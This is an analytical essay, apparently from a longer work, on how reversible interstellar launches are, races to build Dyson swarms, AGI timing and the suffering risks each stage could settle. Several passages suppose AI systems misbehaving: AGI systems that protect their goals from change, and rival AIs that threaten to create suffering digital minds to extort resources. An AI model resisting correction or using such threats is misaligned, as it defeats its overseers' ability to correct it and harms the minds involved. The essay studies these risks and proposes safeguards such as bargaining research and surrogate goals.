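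Builders could also limit what the channel can do. They might require several independent transmitters to agree, or make the craft accept orders to stop an activity but never orders to start one. Under the second rule, a tyrant could switch off a settlement full of happy minds but couldn't order it to torture anyone. For someone mainly worried about suffering, this seems much better than a channel that accepts any order. The builders would still have to define "stop" carefully, since an order to stop providing painkillers could cause suffering.

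### Fixing the values before departure

Builders who don't trust the communication channel or their own successors can lock in the craft's values before launch. Error correction would then keep the settlements' values from diverging, but it would preserve any mistake in the original values just as reliably.

If a billion settlements each have a 1% chance of holding some mistaken value that leads to mass suffering, and the mistakes are independent, then about 10 million settlements will almost certainly go wrong and the other 990 million or so won't. If all the settlements share one set of values, there is a 99% chance that none goes wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of bad settlements is 10 million in both cases, so binding the settlements to shared values doesn't by itself reduce expected suffering.

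Binding settlements to fixed values before launch helps if it makes mistakes less likely. A civilization with only one set of values to get right can spend centuries checking it, which it couldn't do for a billion separate constitutions. But independent settlements can learn from each other. If one discovers that a common kind of digital worker is in pain, it can tell its neighbours, and some may change how they treat these workers. Settlements with fixed values might receive the same evidence and carry on as before. Fixed values therefore look attractive only if the builders are much better at finding mistakes before launch than the settlers would be afterwards.

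The harm a mission could do also depends on how ambitious its fixed values are. A craft could carry orders to occupy a star system, keep others out and create no minds until it receives permission. If permission never came, the system would stay empty. People who hope for a large and happy civilization would see this as an enormous loss, but it wouldn't create suffering. A craft with orders to fill the system with what its builders take to be happy minds would do great harm if they were wrong about what makes a mind happy.

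### A launch to every reachable galaxy

It might take very few decisions to spread one set of values across much of the universe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy humans can still reach. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task humans can perform. They don't claim that anyone could build the equipment today.

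"Eternity in Six Hours", by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, models a 30-gram replicator, the part of the probe that builds copies of itself. That weight includes its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

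The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, which robots build by dismantling Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the available energy to launch material into space. Half of the planet's material is suitable for solar collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. The new collectors power more mining, so the work grows exponentially. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

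Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic fields, send the probes off. A probe therefore needs fuel only to slow down at the other end. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket, plus a probe with no braking rocket:

| Braking method | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes |
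| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The times assume that the launchers use the swarm's whole output, with a third of the sunlight turned into usable energy and half of that lost in the launch. The probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of space to slow it down, so it would suit only the most distant galaxies. Each galaxy needs two of the slower probes, in case one hits a dust particle, or 40 of the fastest.

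The replicator's weight matters more for reversibility than it might appear from these figures. The whole launch could be over before a government had met to discuss it if the replicators weighed 30 grams, but it would take 754 to 11,400 years, depending on the method, if they weighed 500 tonnes. That is still very short by cosmic standards, but it would give opponents many generations to stop the launch.

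Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the design. The less efficient the fission probe's engine is, the more fuel it needs, and its launch mass grows exponentially. They assume that the reaction works at 90% of its theoretical efficiency. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35 and the launch would take two days instead of half an hour, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

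Dust could have a much larger effect. The number of probes needed for one to survive the trip is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. For the fastest probes and the farthest galaxies, this is about 31. Ten times as much dust would multiply the exponent by ten and raise the number to roughly 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that it would then be difficult to reach anything beyond our local group of galaxies without shielding.

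The Milky Way contains much more dust than the space between galaxies. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg said he believed that settling most of the galaxy would still be straightforward with the same technology. But according to the 2013 paper, dust might prevent an intergalactic launch directly from the Sun, and probes would then go first to staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy. This would help anyone who changed their mind after launch. If a staging point were 10,000 light-years away and the craft sent to build it travelled at half the speed of light, people at home would have about 10,000 years to send a message that arrived before the craft. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have about a century.

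In earlier models of expansion, settlers hop from star to star. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes fly straight to their distant targets, so two or three generations of replicators reach nearly every star. This makes it much easier to preserve the original values. If each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting them, the chance of corruption is about 0.2% after two generations and 63% after a thousand. Crossing 50,000 light-years in hops of 50 would take a thousand generations.

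They conclude that the whole project would be easier to control centrally. This seems right about control through design, since a single decision-maker could program all the probes and make the program unchangeable. But it doesn't restore central correction, because the same design that protects the values from drift gives the home civilization fewer chances to correct them. Almost every settlement is built by machines that left before anyone knew how the first settlements had turned out.

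The low energy requirement also makes it hard to stop small groups from leaving. Launching one of the 1-kilogram probes takes about 10^18 joules, including the half lost in the launcher, which is about what Stross estimated for his much heavier and slower craft. Armstrong and Sandberg note that an oppressed or criminal group could flee towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that by the time anyone worked out its direction, it would be too late to catch it.

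They think the best way to prevent this is to get there first. A dominant group might cover most of the universe with "police probes" that stay out of sight and stop unauthorised activity, even if the group had no wish to use the galaxies. Police probes with narrow instructions could prevent a great deal of suffering. But sending them would itself be an enormous, irreversible launch, and the probes would enforce any mistake in their instructions everywhere they went. A civilization that feared escapees could therefore feel pressure to lock in its values for the whole universe before it had finished thinking about them.

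### Where later signals cannot reach

A correction always arrives eventually within the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. Beyond them, the expansion of space limits how far a correction can reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls everything that our actions can still influence the "affectable universe". This sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today, and contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. A light signal sent now will never get beyond the sphere, because the galaxies outside it recede too fast.

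On this measure, the sphere's radius shrinks by about one light-year every year, so a signal that leaves next year will not reach quite as far as one that leaves today. The sphere loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume each year, the same yearly loss Ord gives in *The precipice*. Delaying a launch by a few centuries therefore shrinks the reachable space by almost nothing.

For the same reason, a launched probe stays within reach of messages for a long time. The fastest probes in *Eternity in six hours* can reach galaxies now up to about 13 billion light-years away. A radio message sent from home at any time in roughly the next two billion years would eventually reach any of those galaxies. The message might arrive extremely late, and there would be no way to know whether it was needed.

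A response to news from a settlement has a much shorter range, because the craft has to get there, a report has to come back, and then a correction has to go out. Light that leaves now can cover only 16.5 billion light-years in total on today's scale, even if it turns around on the way. Even with a craft travelling at almost the speed of light and immediate replies, the three trips therefore fit only if the settlement is within 5.5 billion light-years. That sphere has 1/27 of the volume of the affectable universe, or less than 4%. The home civilization could still send corrections to the rest of the affectable universe, but not in response to reports from settlements there.

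These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this isn't settled and that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion doesn't keep accelerating, replies might reach much more distant settlements, but they would still take billions of years.

### Ranking four kinds of launch

The table ranks four kinds of launch from the easiest to the hardest to reverse.

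| Launch | What could still correct it | How long that would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow settlement craft | Faster ships, or messages if the settlers listen | About 39 years to overtake a craft at 10% of light speed on its way to Alpha Centauri |
| Fast craft open to updates | Messages from whoever controls the channel | As long as the craft obeys and the channel stays in good hands |
| Fast craft with fixed goals | Force | Perhaps 20 years after arrival, before it has a Dyson swarm |
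| Intergalactic wave | Messages sent blindly, if the probes accept them | Up to billions of years, but with no chance to respond to news from most galaxies |

Slow craft rank first because people at home can correct the launch even if its builders took no precautions. With fast craft, the builders must provide for correction before departure. The first two could switch places for a nearby star, since an AI that reliably obeys a good government would be easier to correct than a stubborn human crew. Over longer distances, slow craft look better again because of the risk that someone captures the communication channel.

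A fast craft with fixed goals is more dangerous than its place in the table suggests if those goals include expansion. Once it has built a Dyson swarm, it could launch an intergalactic wave of its own. Building the swarm would take about 31 years at the rate Armstrong and Sandberg assume for dismantling Mercury, and the craft could send a few probes even sooner. Anyone who wanted to stop the wave would have to stop the first craft within those few decades.

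## What comes first, and how much is decided inside the solar system

Whichever comes first, AGI or an interstellar launch, will change the world in which the other happens. Their order and the time between them therefore matter.

### Forecasts of AGI and of interstellar travel

MacAskill's August 2025 essay for Forethought cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. A system might meet that definition years before AI can do every task as cheaply as any human, which is the standard in *AGI and Lock-in*. But the stricter standard would have to delay the date by a century or more to put AGI after the usual forecasts for interstellar travel.

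Stone also relies on Metaculus in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, which gives a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, a 25% chance of one by 2116, and a similar chance that the first comes after 2500. These figures probably come from the Metaculus question *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?*, where 142 forecasters gave a median of January 2244 and almost the same spread.

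That question is about people crossing into interstellar space, which begins roughly 120 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Alpha Centauri is more than 2,000 times as far away as that boundary. A crew that crossed the boundary and came straight home would count, but an uncrewed craft that settled the whole galaxy would not. So the 2248 forecast is not for the first interstellar launch that matters for suffering risks.

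The first launch could come much earlier than the first crewed trip. Stone notes that we would need to send probes first and might not send humans at all. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, estimates from people active in the field for when humans will first travel to another star range from "at least a century" to "never". The site leans towards "never", because intelligent instruments will always have obvious advantages on such long trips.

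An uncrewed mission could also be too primitive to be a point of no return. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) discusses a symbolic first mission to another star at about the speed of the Voyager probes. It wouldn't require AGI, but the trip would take tens of thousands of years, and a craft built with today's technology couldn't establish a settlement when it arrived.

A settlement craft is much harder to build without AGI, because it would have to carry a human crew and whatever they needed to create an industrial economy with no help from home. AGI isn't strictly a precondition for a launch, but it would be surprising if people managed a launch first, given how far apart the forecasts for the two are.

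### How AGI could shorten the wait

AGI could speed up everything that has to happen before an interstellar launch. So even if the 2045 and 2244 forecasts were about the right events, it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other and conclude that humanity would have about two centuries between AGI and a launch. Suppose a settlement craft is 300 years away at today's rate of progress, and AGI arrives in 20 years. The remaining 280 years of work would take 28 years if progress then became ten times faster, and less than three if it became a hundred times faster. MacAskill expects something like this, with society developing many of the relevant technologies over years or decades.

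The Metaculus forecasts fit poorly with such a rapid change, at least for crewed travel. Forecasters give a 77% chance that AGI arrives by 2045 and a 25% chance that people enter interstellar space by 2113. If AGI does arrive by 2045, these figures imply at most about a 32% chance (0.25/0.77) that people enter interstellar space by 2113. Perhaps the forecasters doubt that AGI will speed up industry so much. Or perhaps they expect machines to travel while people stay at home, in which case an uncrewed launch in 2060 would not surprise them.

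Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will another spacecraft have overtaken Voyager 1* bears more directly on the interval, with a median forecast of 2%. Voyager 1 is about one light-day from Earth, so a craft at 1% of the speed of light would pass it in roughly 100 days. The forecast implies that a launch at that speed is very unlikely in the first four and a half years after AGI. But only 26 people took part, and their average forecast was 6.6%, so some of them gave a probability much higher than the median.

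These numbers make an interval under five years look unlikely but don't rule out one of ten or twenty. Ten or twenty years would be long enough for a government to pass laws about launches, but perhaps too short for a civilization to work out which minds can suffer.

### Whether superintelligence would come first too

If a superintelligence were already in charge when a launch became possible, the launch might not matter much. A commenter on Stone's June 2025 essay argued that superintelligence would come long before an interstellar civilization. The superintelligence would then have time to develop every useful technology and take control of the physical world, so nobody in the settled region could start a catastrophe. The commenter thought this made much of Stone's argument moot.

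Stone replied that transformative AI, which would set off explosive technological growth, would presumably come before superintelligence. Humanity would then probably be able to send settlers to other stars before a superintelligence existed.

Both expect very advanced AI before the launch. They disagree about whether a launch could fit into the period between transformative AI and superintelligence. A launch couldn't fit if explosive growth took ten years to produce a settlement craft but only three to produce a superintelligence. Stone's scenario requires AI research to run into an obstacle that spacecraft engineering avoids, which is possible but doesn't seem like the default.

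The commenter's argument is weaker where it assumes that a superintelligence would govern. Commenting as JordanStone, Stone describes several ways technology could advance rapidly while AI does nothing to solve problems of government. Important people might not trust its advice. Laws or public opinion might keep it out of politics. Several AGIs might work for owners with competing goals, or AI might become very good at building things without becoming wise. This reply is better than the one about timing because it works even if superintelligence comes first.

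Some decisions about space may also come before AGI. Stone expects that states and companies already in control of launch sites, fuel depots, the Moon's poles or access to asteroids will keep an advantage that AI can't easily remove. AI-assisted governments would also inherit whatever institutions and military systems already existed in space. How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. There would be hardly any space industry to inherit if it came in the early 2030s, but one or two companies might dominate asteroid mining if it came closer to 2060.

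### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Stone later proposed a model with three stages at which a single actor could take control of the long-run future. In the first, someone could dominate Earth, probably through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, actors compete for the Sun's energy, and whoever controls a Dyson swarm wins. If that stage also ends without a winner, several powers compete for the galaxy.

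The prize in the second stage is enormous. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. A swarm that caught only 0.1% of the sunlight, and turned a third of it into usable energy, would supply more than six billion times what humanity uses now. (Stone gives a multiple of 700 million, which is too low on this comparison, but the argument would work with either number.)

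Stone argues that anyone who wants to expand across the galaxy should first build a swarm around the Sun. Suppose one group sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, planning to build a swarm there and expand from it, while a second group builds one at home. The first group has no swarm to power its launch. If it uses lasers to push the craft or slow it down, the second group can block the beam as that group gains control of the solar system.

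The second group could also get to Alpha Centauri first. A craft travelling at 10% of the speed of light would take 44 years to arrive. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and turning the last of the material into collectors would take five more, so the home swarm would be complete after about 36 years. A probe that left then at 90% of the speed of light would arrive in about year 41. So a launch by a group that doesn't control the Sun might decide very little.

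This argument doesn't cover a small group that only wants to escape. Such a group could leave before anyone had a swarm and then mistreat any minds it created, even if it could never rule the galaxy.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

A Dyson swarm can power its own growth, because its first collectors supply the energy to mine material for the next ones. Stone points out that in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, robots mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. That is hundredfold growth in four years, or a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a swarm that is 0.1% complete needs about six more years, so roughly 80% of the construction time has already passed.

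If two groups build swarms that double every T months, and one starts L months before the other, then as long as both are still growing, the leader's swarm is larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The table gives this factor for different leads and doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every month | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 64 | 1.8 | 1.07 |
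| 1 year | 4,096 | 3.3 | 1.15 |

The doubling time makes a large difference. Stone calls the five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for building each collector "essentially the doubling time". That can't be right for the last years of the plan, because a swarm that doubled every five years would gain only about 43% of its final size in the last four years, not the plan's 99%. Stone also suggests that after AGI, building a collector might take days or weeks. The third column is therefore probably too slow, and the first may be closer to what an advanced civilization could do.

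Stone estimates that four years of this growth would multiply the first group's collector area by about 80. If the group had started with $500 million of equipment, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion of equipment to match it, and might not be able to build and launch that much.

A lead of this kind doesn't last by itself. The first group eventually runs out of material or sunlight, and a rival one year behind would catch up a year later if nothing stopped it. The leader would have to use its advantage before then. It could attack with lasers or missiles, or build closer to the Sun to shade its rival's collectors. The rival could then build closer still, until one of them reached an orbit where its collectors would overheat or melt.

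The lead needed to win a war depends on how easy defence is. For war between stars, Stone estimates that defence takes a fifth of the resources that attack does. If the same ratio held around the Sun and swarms doubled every seven months, the leader would need a head start of about 16 months to overpower its rival. But much of Stone's case for defence rests on the distances between stars. Inside the solar system, light crosses between swarms in minutes, so an attacker could see the results of each strike, and a shorter lead might be enough.

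Rivals might also notice too late. A company could pass off a swarm as an asteroid mine, hide the work on the far side of the Sun, or turn its collectors edge-on to Earth, so that telescopes would struggle to see them because they would be only a few millimetres thick. Stone gives only about a 20% chance that someone could do this, and doesn't expect it to work for long. One commenter doubted even that, because developing the technology would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret. This objection is convincing for the near future, but less so after AGI, when a company might already own most of the equipment for ordinary mining.

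Stone describes a scenario that requires no secrecy. Transformative AI arrives in 2030, and the countries that allow private companies to mine and sell space resources set the rules for everyone. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them then starts building solar panels from what it mines, to power more mining, about five years ahead of everyone else. Nobody can catch up, and the company ends up controlling the Sun's energy. Stone asks when this became inevitable. It could have been when the company built its first panels, or years earlier, when it gained claims to the best asteroids and nobody thought anything important was at stake.

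### How Stone divides the future between the stages

Stone guesses that the long-run future is about 70% determined in the first stage, about 30% in the second, and almost not at all in the third. Stone gives the third stage so little weight because a race between several powers, each with a swarm, would be unlikely to end with one of them owning the galaxy. Stone suspects that this is a minority view, since MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have implied that races to other stars are important.

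A launch could still be harmful despite the low figure for the third stage. Stone is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, and considers it practically certain that some of the billions of independent civilizations would do terrible things, such as devote a whole swarm to tormenting digital minds. If nobody had gained control by then, the launch would have little effect on who rules, but it might determine whether such suffering happens at all. The estimate appears to leave almost no probability for this case, since 70% and 30% already add up to 100%, but even a 2% chance that competition continues to the stars could matter a great deal for suffering risks.

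### Rivals who start at nearly the same time

Daniel Kokotajlo questioned Stone's confidence that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. He calculated that an industrial base of a billion kilograms would need to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude to process Mercury. If it doubled every month, this would take only about four years, ignoring limits such as waste heat disposal. Stone accepted that the range was a subjective opinion, based mostly on unpublished modelling.

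Kokotajlo's main objection was that if people can build self-replicating industry in space, they can presumably build it on Earth too, and everyone who has the technology will grow as fast as possible. He agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, but thought that was why no such gap would arise. In his view, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

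He seems right that no serious competitor would choose to wait. But if growth is as fast as he suggests, even a short accidental delay could leave a rival far behind. With monthly doubling, a rival that started six months late would be 64 times smaller, and laboratories and governments often miss deadlines by that much. His objection is stronger if growth is slower, because small delays then make little difference.

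Stone replied that a weaker power could overtake the leader by changing strategy. While richer countries spent their resources competing on Earth, the weaker power could use existing mines and factories in space, or make an investment so large that others wouldn't consider it. Stone thought no economy on Earth could compete with a swarm, though a much more intelligent AI on Earth might still defeat the swarm's owner. That concession matters because the leader on Earth would probably have the best AI, and it would have a strong reason to stop a weaker rival before the swarm was large.

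Another commenter, Tom, suggested that growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone needed to go to space. This depends on whether growth is super-exponential, meaning that an economy's percentage growth rate rises as it gets bigger. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, a country that starts with 60% of the world's resources keeps 60%. But suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of the total, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger economy has 86% of the total by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

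An economy could probably grow a hundredfold without leaving Earth, because the sunlight that reaches the planet carries nearly 9,000 times the energy humanity uses now. Trade and stolen technology could help the smaller country keep up, and the larger one might hit some other limit first. Still, if Tom's account of growth is right, Stone's second stage would often begin after the winner was clear.

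Stone didn't dispute this possibility and said the second stage might not matter much. Blocking rivals' access to space, or claiming resources there first, could still give a first mover an extra advantage. The 30% for the second stage therefore looks less secure than the claim that control of the Sun matters more than a head start to other stars. Both objections suggest that more is decided on Earth, soon after AGI, than Stone's figures imply.

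### Why Stone's and MacAskill's estimates don't conflict

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. On Stone's figures, the future is almost entirely determined before anyone settles another star. These estimates don't conflict, because they measure different things.

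Stone judges how much of humanity's trajectory is decided at each of three stages, mainly by asking when someone could take control. MacAskill instead asks how much less uncertain the future's value will be by 2100. One actor could gain complete control while the future's value remained very uncertain, because that actor might be wise or cruel, or might later change their mind.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so the variance is 2,500. Someone then takes permanent control. A good ruler raises the chance of 100 to 80%, and a bad one lowers it to 20%. In either case, the variance falls by 36%, to 1,600. Stone could then say that the struggle for control was over, and MacAskill could say that it had resolved only about a third of the uncertainty.

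MacAskill's estimate also covers a fixed period, up to the end of the century, while each of Stone's stages lasts until someone wins. Stone thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, so the second stage might last until about 2120. If AGI came later than expected, even the first stage might continue after 2100.

Neither estimate is specifically about suffering, and the value of the future could become much more certain while the risk of mass suffering hardly changed. Suppose most of the variance in value came from whether a safe and decent civilization would also become a magnificent one. An event that settled this would greatly reduce MacAskill's variance, but it might not change a separate 1% chance that the civilization would create trillions of miserable minds.

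## Which suffering risks depend on which moment

How much AGI or an interstellar launch determines the risk depends on where the suffering would come from. A tyrant could start tormenting digital minds immediately after gaining power, without any spacecraft, while a cruel settlement at another star can't exist until someone has left the solar system.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) groups suffering risks (s-risks) by cause. An agential s-risk is one that someone causes on purpose. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of some other aim, as when animals suffer because farmers want cheap meat. A natural s-risk arises without anyone's involvement, as when wild animals suffer from hunger and disease.

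The cause of suffering matters for timing because it affects what can end it. Deliberate cruelty ends only if the culprits change their minds or lose power. Incidental suffering could end as soon as the people responsible learn about it, provided they care and the alternative doesn't require giving up too much. Natural suffering continues until someone willing to help can reach the victims.

Baumann, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, warns against assuming that the scenario that comes to mind most easily is typical, since the risk may be spread over many sources. Althaus and Gloor, in an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, write that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. For example, if five unrelated dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.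 The table compares five possible dangers.

| Danger | What AGI could settle | What stays open until launch | What people could still correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel ruler | Who rules, and whether anyone can remove them | Whether the cruelty spreads to other stars | Almost nothing, unless the ruler relents and the craft still obey |
| Digital labour | Whether anyone powerful cares about the workers | Which designs the settlers take with them | A lot, if the settlers accept better designs |
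| Threats between AI systems | How the systems bargain, and whether they have rivals | How many independent rivals there will be | Future bargaining, but not threats already carried out |
| Wild animals on other worlds | Whether anyone enforces a ban | Whether life from Earth spreads | A lot if the planet has only microbes, less if it has animals |
| Settlement that turns to torture | Whether guardians or fixed values travel with the settlers | Whether independent settlements exist at all | Very little |

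### A cruel ruler with permanent power

Psychological research gives some support to MacAskill's worry that would-be dictators are unusually prone to sadism. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism tends to occur with Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), which may help sadistic people gain power.

A ruler could cause an s-risk without enjoying cruelty if he believed his victims deserved to suffer. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to reform them or deter others, and hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this feeling. A dictator who thought this way might torment digital copies of his enemies for as long as he ruled. Progress in AI alignment could make this danger worse, because a tyrant needs AI systems that obey him.

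Interstellar launch would let a cruel dictator repeat his cruelty at 100 billion stars. If he already controls who may leave, the launch gives nobody else a new chance to stop him, but it may end his own ability to stop. Suppose he sends out probes with fixed orders to build prisons, and relents a century later. He could close the prisons at home that day, but the probes would carry on. His subjects would have lost their chance to stop him once AGI secured his power, but he could still have prevented the cruelty from spreading to other stars until the probes launched.

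### Digital minds used as labour

A civilization that spans many stars might need an enormous amount of computation, and it could let the minds that do this work suffer as a by-product. Most slaveholders wanted cheap labour rather than suffering, but they allowed the suffering because, as DiGiovanni notes, they gave the victims too little moral weight. Factory farming shows how large the scale of such suffering can become. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from around 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

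Much depends on how hard it is to design a worker that doesn't suffer. If this costs nothing, even mildly decent owners will probably do it. If it reduces output by 5%, owners who care only a little may refuse. Althaus and Gloor point out that an AI with no concern for suffering would accept suffering for even the slightest benefit.

Scientific research could cause suffering in the same way. A civilization that wanted to predict what aliens might be like could simulate the evolution of many kinds of life. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain creatures that feel, generations of them would suffer hunger and predation, and intervening to help them would spoil the results.

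An AI that shares human values might not prevent this. Lukas Gloor worries that people will give such an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out, for example, insect-like digital minds. An AI with an arbitrary goal would ignore those minds too, but an AI with human values might create more of them because people value sentient life. They could perhaps be animals in a nature simulation or characters in a game.

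The suffering could begin long before a launch, since a Dyson swarm around the Sun could run a vast number of minds. While all the workers are in the solar system, people who discover that a design causes pain can replace every copy within hours or days. After a launch, they can send a new design by radio, and settlers who never wanted the suffering have little reason to refuse it if it works just as well. Incidental suffering is therefore the easiest kind to correct from a distance, as long as the owners care. If they don't, discovering that a design causes pain won't help the workers, even in the solar system.

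### Threats between powerful AI systems

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could still have a reason to cause it if a rival cares. It could threaten to create huge numbers of miserable minds unless the rival gives up resources.

Suppose the threatening AI would gain 100 if its rival gave in, and has committed itself to carrying out the threat otherwise, which would make it lose 1. The threat is worthwhile on average if the rival has more than a 1 in 101 chance of giving in. Digital minds could make such threats attractive because making them suffer might take very few resources. A rival with a reputation for never giving in would deter a well-informed AI from threatening it. But if the threatening AI misjudged its rival, the minds would suffer even though neither AI had wanted this.

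Developers may be able to prevent this when they build the systems. DiGiovanni describes research on bargaining methods that rival AIs would each have reason to adopt. Developers could also give an AI a surrogate goal, which changes its preferences so that conflict does less harm. For example, they might train it to dislike some harmless event as much as it dislikes torture, in the hope that blackmailers would threaten the harmless event instead. Laboratories could coordinate too, because systems they train separately might have incompatible standards for a fair deal.

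Once AGI systems are powerful and protect their goals from change, it may be too late to improve how they bargain. The crucial moment for this danger is therefore the development of AGI, possibly before anyone has gained permanent control.

If one AI system took over completely, it would have nobody to threaten, though Gloor notes that it might meet aliens in the distant future. Launches by independent groups could create new rivals much sooner, but the distance between them would make extortion slower and less reliable. A blackmailer at Alpha Centauri would have to wait almost nine years for a reply from our solar system to each demand, and might struggle to prove that it had carried out a threat.

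### Wild animals on other worlds

People could spread wildlife by terraforming planets (making them habitable) or by directed panspermia (sending microbes to seed them with life). DiGiovanni argues that if nobody protected the resulting animals from predators and disease, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. There may be little economic reason to do this when digital minds are so much more efficient, but people who value untouched nature for its own sake wouldn't accept a digital substitute.

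The risk from sending microbes to other planets may depend less on AGI than the other risks do, because a small group might be able to aim a capsule of microbes at a nearby planet without AGI. This also wouldn't be the kind of interstellar launch that matters for the other risks, because microbes can't build more spacecraft. A powerful AI-run government could enforce a ban, but it would have to catch every capsule.

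People would have a very long time to correct the mistake of seeding a planet with microbes. On Earth, roughly three billion years passed between the first microbes and the first animals. If evolution took even roughly as long elsewhere, a later expedition could reach a seeded planet anywhere in the galaxy before any animals appeared. It would then have to sterilise the planet or be ready to look after whatever evolved, and people who value untouched nature might object to both. If terraformers released animals from Earth, there would be no such delay.

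A launch could reduce suffering rather than add to it if animals are already suffering on other planets, because nobody can help them without travelling there. Gloor thinks settlers are more likely to create astronomical suffering than to find it, because the universe looks so empty. DiGiovanni adds that anyone able to relieve suffering across the galaxy could also increase it. It therefore seems safer to make future settlers more willing to help than to make settlement more likely.

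### A settlement that turns to torture

A settlement might treat its digital minds well for a thousand years and then start to torture them. The launch matters most for this risk, which can't arise without a settlement. The people who launch could still rule it out beforehand by using AGI to keep settlements faithful to decent values or to station a guardian in each system. Once the torture began, distance and the advantages of defence would make it very hard to stop.

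Any one settlement might be very unlikely to do this, but there could be a billion of them.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone argues that a small risk becomes a near certainty when enough independent actors run it for long enough. Stone has since applied this to s-risks. If each of N settlements independently has a probability p of committing an atrocity, then each has a probability 1 − p of not committing one. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one atrocity is

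1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses a purely illustrative p of one in a million.

| Settlements | Chance of at least one atrocity | Expected number of atrocities | Expected share of settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | 1,000 | 1 in a million |

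Stone's conclusion is correct on these assumptions. With a billion settlements, the chance that none commits an atrocity is about 1 in 10^434. But the expected share of settlements that commit one stays the same however many there are.

### One controller or a billion settlements

Now suppose a single controller rules all billion systems and has a 1% chance, also an illustrative number, of causing the same harm in every one. The chance of no atrocity anywhere is then 99%, far higher than with independent settlements. But the expected number of systems with an atrocity is 10 million, which is 10,000 times the 1,000 expected with independent settlements.

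The comparison depends on how likely the controller and each independent settlement are to commit an atrocity. If each settlement had a 2% chance, independence would be worse on both measures. Stone expects that anyone who seized control of the long-term future would probably do something awful, so the controller's probability would be far above 1%. A controller that came to power legitimately and spent centuries working out which minds can suffer might have a much lower probability.

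The length of time also matters, since p covers a settlement's whole history. Suppose instead that each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting to commit atrocities. If the atrocities never end, about 63% of settlements will be committing them after 100 million years. If they last ten centuries on average, only about one settlement in 100,000 will be committing them at any given time. So even among independent settlements, the share committing atrocities can become large if those settlements never recover, and defence dominance would make it harder for others to reform them.

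Having many settlements is also less of a safeguard if their values are correlated. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all billion settlements launch with the same mistake, such as a worker design that nobody realises is in pain. The expected share is then slightly over 0.1%, and the controller's 1% is only about ten times higher. Correlation seems to matter most for digital labour, because many settlements may use the same designs, and less for the risk of a sadistic leader taking over one settlement.

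Atrocities can also differ greatly in severity, so counting them isn't enough if some are deliberate. If the controller's mistake would leave workers in mild pain, while the rare bad settlements would try to cause as much agony as possible and produce 100,000 times as much suffering per star, expected suffering would be ten times greater under independence. If instead the controller would be sadistic and the settlements negligent, expected suffering would be a billion times greater under central control.

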